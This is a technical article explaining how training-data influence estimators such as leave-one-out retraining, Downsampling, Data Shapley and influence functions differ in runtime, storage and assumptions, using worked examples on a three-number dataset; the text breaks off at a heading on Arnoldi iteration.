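# Comparing training-data influence estimators by runtime, storage and assumptions

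## What influence estimators measure and how their costs and assumptions are counted

Training data influence analysis measures how individual training examples affect what a trained model does. People use it to find mislabelled or maliciously planted examples, to choose training data and to explain particular predictions. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s were already studying how much a single outlier could change a fitted line. In ordinary least-squares regression, one outlier can move the line arbitrarily far. For a neural network, measuring influence exactly can require repeating the whole of training, so researchers have built influence estimators, which approximate it with less computation. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) compares seven of the best-known methods by the time, memory and disk space they need and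 by their assumptions about the model and its training.

### Training, gradients and curvature

A model is a function with p adjustable numbers, called its parameters and written θ. A large language model has billions of them. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss over n training examples small.

A minimal case has one parameter and three training examples, the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The model predicts the same number, θ, every time, and the loss on an example z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The test point, the case whose prediction we want to explain, is 2. The average training loss is lowest at the mean of the data, so the trained θ is 3, and the loss at the test point is ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5.

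For a model with p parameters, the gradient of the loss is a list of p numbers, each giving how fast the loss rises as one parameter increases. In the three-number case, it is θ − z.

| Point | Loss at θ = 3 | Gradient at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training example 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Training example 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Training example 6 | 4.5 | −3 |
| Test point 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly subtracting the gradient, multiplied by a small constant called the learning rate, from the parameters. At θ = 0 the average gradient is −3, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the first step moves θ to 1.5. The second moves it to 2.25, and every further step halves the remaining distance to 3. T is the number of steps. Large models use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples because using all the data at every step would take too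 long.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, or how sharply the loss curves. In the example, the average gradient is θ − 3, which grows by 1 for each unit of θ, so the Hessian is 1. Curvature matters to influence because removing an example shifts the parameters only slightly where the loss curves sharply, but can shift them a long way where the loss is nearly flat.

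### Pointwise and leave-one-out influence

Pointwise influence is the effect of one training example on the model's loss at one test point. The usual way to make this exact is to train the model twice, once with the example and once without. Leave-one-out (LOO) influence is the difference:

LOO influence of zᵢ on z_test = L(z_test; θ₋ᵢ) − L(z_test; θ)

Here L is the loss, θ is the parameters after training on all the examples, and θ₋ᵢ is the parameters after training on all of them except example i. A positive value means that removing the example raised the test loss, so including it had lowered the loss. Removing the 6 from the three-number data changes the trained θ to 1.5 and reduces the test loss from 0.5 to 0.125. The influence of the 6 is therefore −0.375, which means that including it had made the prediction worse.

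The sign of an influence score often causes confusion. Koh and Liang, whose 2017 paper brought influence functions (an estimator from robust statistics) into deep learning, reported the effect of giving an example slightly more weight. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*, this flips the sign relative to leaving the example out. The order of subtraction also reverses when the measure is accuracy, where higher is better. Hammoudeh (2022), in *Training-Set Influence Analysis and Estimation*, uses this order for a cat-or-dog classifier. Dropping one training image leaves the test prediction correct, so its influence is 1 − 1 = 0, while dropping another makes the prediction wrong, so its influence is 1 − 0 = 1.

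Neural network training starts from random parameters and uses a random batch order, but the formula assumes that the same data always gives the same model. Two runs on identical data can disagree about a test point by more than one missing example would explain. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the quantity to estimate as an average over that randomness. A second limitation is that pointwise influence measures the effect of one example at a time. If a dataset contains two copies of the same sentence, removing either one alone may change almost nothing, while removing both changes a lot. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples generally have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate influences.

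Estimators fall into three families. Retraining methods train the model again on altered data and compare the results. Final-model methods use gradients, and sometimes curvature, computed at the trained parameters. Methods that follow the whole training run use checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, to trace an example's effect through the training steps. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that looking only at the final parameters misses what happened earlier in training.

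Some estimators measure something other than leave-one-out influence. TracIn, which follows the training run, keeps the dataset fixed and credits each example with the fall in test loss during the steps that used it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, judge estimators against trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO), the change in test loss when the example is left out of one step of one recorded run and the rest of the run proceeds as before. Because their targets differ, two estimators can rank the same examples differently without either being wrong.

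### Four measures of cost

Full runtime is the time needed to compute the influence of all n training examples on the first test point, including any preparation. Incremental runtime is the added time for each further test point. Working memory, known in the literature as space complexity, is the memory a computation uses while it runs. Storage is the disk space needed for anything kept between queries, such as retrained models, checkpoints or gradients.

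Full and incremental time need separate columns because the number of queries determines which estimator is faster. Suppose an email provider's customers complain about messages that its spam filter misfiled, and an engineer wants to know which training emails were to blame. One estimator takes 100 hours to prepare and then a minute per complaint. Another needs no preparation but takes two hours per complaint. For a single complaint, the second is about fifty times faster. From the 51st complaint onward, the first has taken less time in total, and at a thousand complaints it has used about 117 hours against 2,000. If a table listed only full time, the second estimator would look better even to an engineer with a thousand complaints. If it listed only incremental time, the first would look better even to an engineer with one. These figures are invented, but the pattern occurs in practice.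 Hammoudeh and Lowd note that influence functions can need several hours for one test point, so with enough test points even retraining may be faster.

Using more storage can reduce incremental time, the time needed for each new test point. If an engineer retrains many models and deletes each one after recording its test loss, they need almost no disk space but have to retrain the models for the next test point. Keeping the models avoids this retraining but takes a lot of disk space. Hammoudeh and Lowd list retraining methods as having the largest storage and the smallest incremental time, so both figures assume that all the models are kept.

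Derived runtimes and storage requirements are usually given in O-notation. O(np) means that the runtime or storage grows at most in proportion to n times p once the problem is large. The notation leaves out the constant factor, which can be the difference between minutes and days. The usual accounting is also inconsistent. For retraining, Hammoudeh and Lowd count each training step as one unit, however large the model, so a training run takes O(T). For gradient methods, they count the p multiplications needed to compare two gradients. A training step also takes longer on a larger network, but retraining formulas omit p by convention. Its absence doesn't mean that retraining is p times faster than a gradient method whose formula includes it.

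### The assumptions and real networks

The mildest assumption is differentiability, which means that the loss has a gradient, so a tiny change in a parameter produces a proportionately tiny change in the loss. Networks trained by gradient descent largely satisfy it, apart from kinks at isolated points in some common components. Decision trees do not, because they split data at hard thresholds, so a gradient estimator has to be adapted before it works on them. The representer point method, which uses only the final model, requires less than some other estimators because it needs a differentiable loss but not a differentiable model.

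Convexity means that the training loss has one basin, so any local minimum is the global one. The three-number example is convex: wherever θ starts, it ends at 3. Influence functions need strict convexity, which also makes the minimum unique, because their derivation predicts how that one point shifts when an example is given less weight. Networks don't meet this condition, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not what the network computes. An exercise in *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, is to show that a layer of d units gives every minimum at least d! equivalents, which is more than 3.6 million for ten units.

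Convexity is a more reasonable assumption near the end of training, though. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million parameters and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run. From each checkpoint, they continued training on a convex quadratic approximation of the loss. Starting from the 90% checkpoint, the approximation predicted the fall in the true loss to within a tenth for a further 8.4 to 10% of the training budget, depending on batch size. Starting from the 10% checkpoint, it stayed that accurate for at most 0.3% of the budget. This is decent support for treating the loss around a nearly finished model as convex, but weaker support for influence estimates, because the experiment tracked the overall loss without removing any examples, and the approximation omits the part of the Hessian that can curve downward.

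Stationarity means that training has reached parameters where the total training gradient is zero. The individual gradients can be nonzero if they cancel, as 2, 1 and −3 do in the table above. Stationarity is separate from convexity. The three-number run stopped at θ = 2.25 has a convex loss but is not stationary, while a network can be stationary at one of its millions of equivalent minima even though its loss is not convex. In practice, engineers stop training early to save time and to avoid fitting the training data too closely. As a result, if someone removes an example and resumes training from the final parameters, much of the change in the parameters comes from the extra training and not from the missing example, as Rohit and Laird (2024) explain in *Importance of training data points*.

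Training in stages makes this worse. Developers typically train a chatbot on a large body of text and then on a smaller set of conversations, so the final parameters may no longer be at a minimum for the first dataset. Bae and colleagues add that influence functions cannot separate the stages or account for when an example appeared in training.

A linear model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. No deep network is linear as a whole, but the last layer of a classifier usually is. An estimator that assumes linearity can therefore treat the earlier layers as a fixed function that turns inputs into features, and analyse only the last layer. The estimate then omits any effect a training example had on the earlier layers.

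The last assumption concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Methods that follow the training run must account for this rule, and most derivations use plain SGD, where each step uses only the current batch's gradient. According to Deng and colleagues, modern models almost universally use AdamW instead. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses these averages to set a separate step size for each parameter. An example seen at step 100 therefore affects step 101 through the averages as well as through the parameters, and a formula for plain SGD omits the effect through the averages.

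An estimator can still be useful when its assumptions are violated. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, a 2025 paper, calls the effectiveness of influence functions in deep learning "perhaps surprising" given that their derivation relies on unrealistic assumptions. Experiments are needed to measure how much each violation reduces an estimator's accuracy.

### The Hessian as a cost and as an assumption

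The Hessian has p² entries. For the 150-million-parameter model above, that is 2.25 × 10¹⁶ numbers, or about 90 petabytes at four bytes each. Computing and inverting the matrix directly takes time of order np² + p³. Practical methods avoid storing the matrix by computing only its product with a given vector. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimate that one such product takes roughly as much computation as two gradient passes over the same data. Influence functions need the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, called an inverse-Hessian-vector product, and an iterative solver may need many Hessian-vector products to approximate it.

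Inverting the Hessian also requires an assumption about the loss. The inverse exists only if the loss has no perfectly flat direction in parameter space, and it describes a minimum only if the loss curves upward in every direction. Convexity alone is not enough, because a convex loss can be flat in some directions. Some methods that follow the training run multiply by the Hessian at every step, which adds computation but requires neither an inverse nor a minimum.

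The standard fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that the inverse exists. The user has to choose the constant, often with no true influence values to check it against, and if it is too small the calculation can diverge. Damping also changes the estimates, and it changes them more in directions with low curvature. In a direction with curvature 10, damping of 0.01 reduces the inverse by a tenth of a percent. In a direction with curvature 0.001, it reduces the inverse from 1,000 to about 91. A training example that acts mainly along the flat direction therefore loses most of its estimated influence, while one that acts along the steep direction keeps nearly all of it, so the choice of constant can change how examples rank.

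## Derived costs and assumptions of retraining methods

Retraining methods train the model again on altered data, so they need neither the Hessian nor a choice of damping. The three main ones are leave-one-out retraining, Downsampling and Data Shapley. They train on different subsets, so they differ in what they measure and in the runtime and storage they need. Below, D is the full training set and L(S) is the loss at the test point of a model trained on the subset S.

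The formulas for all three methods use only values of L(S). Anyone who can run the training procedure can compute them, so they need no gradients and work for decision trees as well as networks. They don't require convexity or stationarity either, because they retrain the model on different data instead of predicting where training would have ended. If the usual procedure stops early or settles in a poor minimum, the retrained models do the same and the comparison is still fair. But the engineer needs the original data and the full training recipe, with settings such as the learning rate fixed across runs.

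### Leave-one-out retraining

The definition of leave-one-out influence is already a procedure:

LOO(i) = L(D without i) − L(D)

An engineer trains one model on all n training examples and then n more models, each with a different example left out. At T steps per run, this takes (n + 1)T steps, or O(nT). The runs are independent, so with enough machines they can all run at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

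The same models can score the next test point with one forward pass each on the new input, so the additional time is O(n). Keeping n + 1 models of p parameters each takes O(np) storage. Training one model at a time needs O(n + p) working memory, for that model and the n scores.

For the training numbers 1, 2 and 6 and the test point 2, the procedure takes four runs:

| Left out | Trained θ | Test loss | LOO influence |
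|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.5 | |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.125 | +0.625 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

The 1 gets more credit than the 2, even though the 2 equals the test point. This is because the 1 does more to offset the 6, which pulls the mean too high.

### Why noisy training multiplies the runs

Unlike the three-number model, a network can train to a different θ each time, so each retrained model gives one draw from a range of possible results. Suppose the score records whether the model classifies the test point correctly. Each run then returns 1 or 0, with a variance of at most 1/4. The average of r independent runs has a variance of at most 1/(4r), so its standard deviation is at most 1/(2√r). Setting this bound equal to the engineer's desired precision σ gives r = 1/(4σ²). A precision of 0.1 takes 25 runs, and a precision of 0.01 takes 2,500.

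To estimate each example's effect with standard deviation σ, leave-one-out retraining needs 1/(4σ²) runs for every example it leaves out. With 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, the total is 1.25 million runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, give the same scaling, n/σ² for n examples, and also put the total for a dataset of this size in the millions. If the score is a loss instead of a right-or-wrong result, the variance of the loss replaces the 1/4 and may be larger.

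Sharing random choices between runs can cancel some of the noise. For a leave-one-out test, *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 text sequences with 50 random seeds. For each seed, it trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each left out a different sequence, all with the same starting parameters and batches. Testing those 50 sequences took 2,550 runs, and testing all 1,024 would take 51,250. Independent seeds also work if there are enough of them. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* found, in a test on a small network, that predicted leave-one-out effects approached a 90% correlation with retrained models after averaging over hundreds of seeds.

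### Downsampling

A model trained without example 7 helps to score example 7 and no other. Feldman and Zhang's method, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call Downsampling, gets more out of each run:

1. Draw K random subsets of the training data, each containing m of the n examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss at the test point.
3. For each example, take the average loss of the models trained without it and subtract the average loss of the models trained with it.

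Downsampling(i) = mean of L(S) over subsets without i − mean of L(S) over subsets with i

Every model counts towards every example's score, because it was trained either with that example or without it. With m = 0.7n, about 0.7K models include a given example and 0.3K leave it out. For right-or-wrong results, the variance of the difference is then at most about 1/(4 × 0.7K) + 1/(4 × 0.3K), or 1.19/K. The limit of 1/4 on each result's variance already allows for the random choice of the other examples in the subset. This bound doesn't depend on the number of examples, n, so a precision of 0.1 takes about 120 models for all the examples together, compared with 1.25 million for leave-one-out retraining on 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang prove a looser bound that also doesn't depend on n. For 2,000 models, it guarantees a typical error below 0.05, while the calculation above gives 0.024.

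The full time is O(KT), the incremental time is O(K) forward passes, and the K saved models take O(Kp) storage. Hammoudeh and Lowd leave out the arithmetic in step 3, which takes on the order of Kn additions per test point. For the largest experiment below, that is 2.6 billion additions, which a modern processor completes in seconds.

Feldman and Zhang used m = 0.7n for all three of their labelled image datasets. The hours below are their time per pass through the data multiplied by the number of passes.

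| Dataset | Training images (n) | Models (K) | Time per model | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 4,000 | 3.5 minutes | 230 hours |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 4,000 | 4 hours | 16,000 hours |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 2,000 | 50 hours | 100,000 hours |

Each ImageNet run used eight graphics processors, and each of the others used one. Downsampling used about 640 times fewer runs on ImageNet than training once without each image, and 12 to 15 times fewer on the two smaller datasets. The ImageNet ratio assumes 1,281,167 training images, the number that *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists for an edition of the annual competition with 50,000 validation images. Feldman and Zhang's test set was about that size, since they report that 1,462 test images made up 2.92% of it. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the training set as more than 14 million images, which would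 raise the ratio to about 7,000, but their figure seems to count the whole ImageNet database.

Storage shrinks by the same factor. The ImageNet network, ResNet-50, has roughly 25 million parameters and takes up about 100 megabytes, so two thousand copies take up about 200 gigabytes. One copy for each left-out image would take up nearly 130 terabytes.

These savings depend on the assumption that models trained on 70% of the data approximate the full model, an assumption leave-one-out retraining doesn't make. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the subset models classified 72.3% of test images correctly, compared with about 76% for a model trained on all the data. A larger m would bring the subset models closer to the full model, but each example would be left out of fewer models.

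Training on subsets can also give more credit to duplicates, which may get almost none from leave-one-out retraining. In Downsampling, if an image has one duplicate and either copy is enough to teach the model, the other copy is missing from about 30% of the subsets, so each gets about 30% of the credit it would get alone. Someone looking for the source of a prediction may prefer this result, but it does not estimate leave-one-out influence on the full dataset. It also describes the training procedure on average rather than the particular model that made the prediction.

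Scoring groups of examples is harder because few models leave out a whole group. For a given group of five, only about 0.3⁵ of the subsets, or 0.24%, omit all five examples, which is about five models out of 2,000. Even for single examples, Feldman and Zhang trusted only large effects. They ran the CIFAR-100 experiment twice with 2,000 models each and chose a cut-off of 0.15, a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of a correct answer. About 82% of the training-test pairs above the cut-off in each run were also above it in the other.

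In the three-number example, the subsets of two give test losses of 0.125 for {1, 2}, 1.125 for {1, 6} and 2 for {2, 6}. The model without the 1 has a loss of 2 and the two models with it average 0.625, so the 1 scores +1.375. The 2 scores +0.0625 and the 6 scores −1.4375. These scores contain an error because a model trained with the 1 has only one other example, while the model trained without it has two. In their proof, Feldman and Zhang correct for this by using subsets of size m − 1 for the models without the example. In practice they skip the correction, because one image in thousands makes almost no difference. With only three numbers the difference is large, and the corrected scores are +3.375 for the 1, +3.1875 for the 2 and −1.3125 for the 6.

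### Data Shapley

Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's effect when all the others are present, and Downsampling measures it when about 70% are. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed averaging over every possible number of other examples. They took the formula from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For the loss at one test point it is:

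Shapley(i) = (1/n) Σ [L(S) − L(S with i added)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain example i, including the empty one. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with |S| members, so dividing by it gives every subset size the same total weight. The procedure trains a model on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the data. For three numbers, that means eight models, taking θ = 0 as the model trained on no data. The table shows how much adding each number lowers the test loss.

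| Other numbers present | Adding 1 | Adding 2 | Adding 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2 | −6 |
| One (average of two cases) | 3.375 | 3.1875 | −1.3125 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| Data Shapley (average of the rows) | 2.125 | 1.9375 | −2.5625 |

The leave-one-out scores appear in the row where both other numbers are present, and the corrected Downsampling scores in the row where only one is present. The 6 looks far worse under Data Shapley than under leave-one-out retraining because a model trained on the 6 alone predicts 6. Whether this should count against the 6 depends on the purpose. A model trained on one example would not be deployed, but small subsets can expose effects that the rest of the data would hide. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite evidence that small subsets sometimes make maliciously planted examples easier to detect. Choosing θ = 0 for the empty set matters less, since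 a different starting model would shift all three scores by the same amount.

Ghorbani and Zou argue for the Shapley formula on grounds of fairness. An example that never changes any model's performance should score zero, two interchangeable examples should score the same, and scores for separate test points should add up. Leave-one-out influence also meets these three conditions, although Ghorbani and Zou state that it does not and that only the Shapley formula does, up to a constant factor. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) places leave-one-out influence in a family of formulas that meet them, called semivalues. Among these, only the Shapley value meets a fourth condition, that the scores add up to the total improvement from training. In the example, the Shapley scores sum to 1.5, the fall in test loss from 2 to 0.5, while the leave-one-out scores sum to 1.75. The fourth condition is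 important for dividing a payment among people who supplied data but matters little for ranking examples, and Wang and Jia report that others consider it inessential in machine learning.

The exact calculation takes O(2ⁿT) time for the first test point and O(2ⁿ) forward passes for each additional one, and it needs O(2ⁿp) storage. With only 30 training examples, it would already require more than a billion models, so in practice everyone approximates it.

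### Sampling orders instead of subsets

Equivalently, an example's Shapley value is the average fall in test loss when it is added to the training set, taken over all possible orders of adding the examples. This definition leads to a practical method, which adds the examples one at a time in a random order and retrains after each addition. In the order 6, 2, 1, the test loss goes from 2 to 8, then to 2, then to 0.5, so adding the 2 lowers the loss by 6. In the order 1, 2, 6, adding the 2 lowers it by only 0.375. The average for the 2 over all six orders is 1.9375, as before.

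Each order takes n training runs and gives one measurement for every example. The number of orders needed depends on the precision required, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a sufficient number. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and performance is measured by test accuracy, from 0 to 1. About 2,120 orders, or 2.1 million training runs, guarantee with 95% confidence that no example's score is off by more than 0.1. But the 1,000 scores add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.001, and an error of 0.1 could be far larger than that. The bound assumes the worst case, and real scores usually converge in fewer orders. Hammoudeh and Lowd put the usual requirement at about n orders, which means n² models, O(n²T) time, and O(n²p) storage if the models are kept for reuse.

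*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) reduces the number of runs by using each trained model in the estimates for all the examples, much as Downsampling does. The method trains on random subsets whose sizes follow a chosen distribution, estimates the differences between pairs of Shapley values, and then solves for the values. It takes on the order of n(log n)² runs, instead of n² log n, for the same guarantee on the combined error.

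To save time, Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, from Ghorbani and Zou, stops training within each order once the model's performance comes within a set tolerance of the full model's. It gives the remaining examples zero for that order. This assumes that late additions to a large dataset change performance little. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points, small enough to compute exact values, its scores had a correlation of 0.984 to 0.995 with the exact values.

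The stopping rule is riskier for a single test point than for average accuracy on a large test set, because the loss on one point can match the full model's by chance. In the three-number example, a model trained on the 1 alone has the same test loss as the full model, 0.5. The rule would stop there and assign the 2 and the 6 zero contribution, although adding either one next would change the loss.

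Gradient Shapley, from the same paper, replaces each retraining with a single gradient step on the newly added example. One order takes one pass through the data, so n orders take O(n²) steps instead of O(n²T). Each additional test point still takes O(n²) forward passes. The method also loses the main advantage of retraining, because it needs a differentiable loss and a model that learns by gradient descent. Ghorbani and Zou found that its scores correlated with those of the truncated method at 0.94 to 0.97 for logistic regression on 1,000 synthetic points, but at 0.62 for a small network on clothing images. The lower correlation is not surprising, because a single pass with one step per example is a crude substitute for training a network.

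### Nearest-neighbour surrogates

For one kind of model, exact Shapley values are cheap. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier has no training phase. It stores the examples, finds the k most similar to the test input, and predicts from their labels. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, score a set of examples by the number of correct labels among the k nearest, divided by k. They sort the examples from nearest (1) to farthest (n) and work inwards. Let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the test point's label and 0 if not:

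sₙ = cₙ / n

sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/k × min(k, i)/i

The recursion works because swapping two examples adjacent in distance order can change the prediction only if fewer than k closer examples are present. The fraction min(k, i)/i is the weight of the subsets where that holds. With four examples, k = 1, and labels that are right, wrong, right and right from nearest to farthest, the farthest and third examples each score 0.25. The second scores 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the nearest scores −0.25 + 1 = 0.75. The scores add up to 1 because the nearest example has the right label, so the classifier is correct.

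Once the distances are known, sorting takes O(n log n) time and the recursion takes O(n). Every new test point needs its own distances and sort, so the incremental time equals the full time. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million examples. The speed depends on all neighbours having an equal vote. If closer neighbours count for more, the exact calculation takes time on the order of nᵏ.

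Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, extend the idea to other models in which only part of the training data can affect a given prediction, such as decision trees. They prove that any correct algorithm must train at least once on each distinct subset that affects a score, and give one that trains exactly once on each. The method loses its advantage when every example can affect every prediction, and they say that whether this happens depends on the model's architecture.

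An engineer applies the nearest-neighbour method to a network by running the training images through it, taking the features from a late layer, and computing the scores as if a nearest-neighbour classifier made the predictions. These are exact Shapley values for the classifier but only a guess for the network, because the features stay fixed. An experiment by Feldman and Zhang suggests how much of an image's effect can be missed when the features are fixed. To speed up Downsampling on CIFAR-100, they computed features once with a network trained on all the images and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This cut training time by a factor of 720. They counted an image as memorised if including it in training raised the model's chance of classifying it correctly by at least 25 percentage points. Retraining the whole network found 18,099 memorised images, while retraining the last layer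 found 38. The features came from a network that had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training removed almost none of its effect.

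## Derived costs and assumptions of methods that use only the final model

Final-model methods predict the effect of changing the training data from gradients, and often curvature, at the trained parameters. The best known is the influence function. Most of the other methods below compute the same formula with fewer computing resources, and each adds its own approximation.

### Deriving the influence function

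In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapt a result that statisticians had published by 1982. They change an example's weight slightly instead of removing the example, work out how fast the trained parameters move, and assume that the parameters keep moving at that rate until the example is gone. Let R(θ) be the average training loss and H its Hessian at the trained parameters θ. Let gᵢ and g_test be the gradients at θ of the loss on example i and on the test point.

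1. Give example i a little extra weight, ε, and let θ_ε be the parameters that minimise R(θ) + εL(zᵢ; θ). Strict convexity enters here, because without it there may be several minima.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(zᵢ; θ_ε) = 0. This line requires a differentiable loss.
3. Write Δ for the shift θ_ε − θ and approximate both gradients by straight lines around θ. The result is ∇R(θ) + εgᵢ + (H + εHᵢ)Δ ≈ 0, where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on example i alone. This line requires second derivatives.
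4. Drop ∇R(θ), which is zero if training reached a stationary point, and εHᵢΔ, which is a product of two small quantities. That leaves εgᵢ + HΔ ≈ 0.
5. Solve for the shift, Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹gᵢ. Strict convexity enters again, in the form of a Hessian that curves upward in every direction and so has an inverse.
6. Apply the chain rule. The test loss changes by about g_testᵀΔ, its slope times the shift, which equals −ε g_testᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.
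7. Every example has weight 1/n in R, so set ε = −1/n to remove example i.

Influence of zᵢ on z_test ≈ (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

In the three-number example, n is 3, the Hessian is 1 and the test gradient is 1, so each estimate is a third of the training gradient.

| Left out | Gradient | Predicted θ | Retrained θ | Estimated influence | LOO influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.667 | 4 | +0.667 | +1.5 |
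| 2 | 1 | 3.333 | 3.5 | +0.333 | +0.625 |
| 6 | −3 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.375 |

The estimates are in the right order but have the wrong sizes, for two reasons. Step 4 dropped εHᵢΔ, which is not small here. Removing one of the three numbers also removes a third of the curvature, so the real shifts in θ are 1.5 times the predicted ones. Step 6 treats the test loss as a straight line, although it is a parabola with its lowest point at 2. Leaving out the 1 or the 2 moves θ away from that point, and the loss rises faster than the line. Leaving out the 6 moves θ past the lowest point, to 1.5, where the loss is rising again. The line keeps falling, which gives a predicted test loss of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, impossible for a squared error.

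Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. With a thousand copies each of 1, 2 and 6, removing a single copy barely changes θ, and the estimates match leave-one-out influence to within a tenth of a percent.

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, distinguishes this formula from a plain comparison of gradients. Koh and Liang show its effect with a linear classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training 7s are harmful to a test 7, but without H⁻¹ the formula scores every 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training images vary little, because changing the parameters in those directions adds little to the loss on other images.

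If training stopped early, ∇R(θ) isn't zero, so step 4 drops a nonzero term. Koh and Liang find that near a minimum, the resulting error in the parameter shift is roughly the same for every example. In the three-number run stopped at θ = 2.25, each predicted shift is 0.25 lower than at θ = 3. An error like this doesn't change the ranking but can turn a small positive score negative.

Losses with kinks cause a different problem. The hinge loss, which some classifiers use, has two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink. H then contains no information about how close an example is to the kink. Koh and Liang substitute a smooth curve when they compute influence but keep the parameters trained with the original loss.

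### Computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product

Computing and inverting H directly takes np² + p³ time and p² memory. For one model that Koh and Liang tested, a linear classifier with 7,840 parameters, H would fill about 250 megabytes, so direct inversion is practical. For ResNet-50, H would fill 2.5 petabytes.

Koh and Liang compute s_test = H⁻¹g_test once per test point and then take its inner product with each training gradient. This requires one inverse-Hessian-vector product instead of n. They never form H and use only Hessian-vector products, which take O(p) time per example.

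The conjugate gradient method can find s_test by minimising ½tᵀHt − g_testᵀt over vectors t. Each step uses all the training data and takes O(np) time. An exact answer can take p steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation.

Koh and Liang found a stochastic method faster. Later papers call it LiSSA, short for linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm. It starts from r₀ = g_test and repeats

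rⱼ = g_test + (I − Hₛ)rⱼ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix and Hₛ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen example. The recursion adds up a geometric series. In a direction with curvature h between 0 and 1, the inverse is 1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … and so on. For h = 0.5 the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which are already close to the answer, 2. For h = 0.001 the total needs about 2,300 steps to come within 10% of 1,000. This is why LiSSA can need thousands of steps on a network, whose loss is nearly flat in many directions. The series diverges if h is above 2, so users scale the loss down first.

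With t steps and r repeats to average out the noise, scoring all n examples takes O(np + rtp) time. Koh and Liang used 10 repeats of 5,000 steps for 55,000 training images, so the solver sampled fewer examples than the training set contains. When rt is of order n, the total is O(np). Working memory is O(n + p), and the method needs no storage beyond the model. Because s_test differs for every test point, the incremental time is also O(np). Saving the training gradients would avoid recomputing them, but it takes O(np) storage, as much as saving every leave-one-out model.

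### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Damping makes H invertible and also speeds up the solver. Adding 0.01 to a curvature of 0.001 cuts the number of steps from about 2,300 to about 210. Damping matters even more where the loss curves downward. If the curvature h is −0.005, each term of the series is larger than the last, and the total grows without limit unless damping exceeds 0.005.

Adding λ to the diagonal has the same effect as adding a term to the training loss that penalizes distance from the trained parameters. A damped influence function therefore estimates the effect of removing the example and retraining under that penalty. A larger λ makes the calculation more stable but makes the penalized retraining less like ordinary retraining.

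A network that hasn't converged can have many directions of downward curvature, and λ then has to be large enough to offset the strongest of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) avoids this by replacing H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters. Suppose a model outputs θ² and the target is 4, with loss ½(θ² − 4)². The second derivative is 4θ² + 2(θ² − 4), and Gauss-Newton keeps only 4θ². At θ = 1, the true curvature is −2 and the Gauss-Newton value is 4. At θ = 2, where the model fits the target exactly, both are 16.

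G has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible. Multiplying a vector by G takes at least as long as multiplying it by H, so using G improves stability but doesn't save time. It also adds an approximation, because G omits a term of H that is small only where the model fits its training data well.

With G and damping, the formula no longer needs convexity or stationarity, but it estimates a different quantity. Grosse and colleagues describe this quantity, called the proximal Bregman response function, as the solution to a modified retraining problem that starts from the final parameters and penalises changes in both those parameters and the model's predictions. They check their estimates against this function and leave open how well it reflects the effects of real training.

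### Arnoldi iteration

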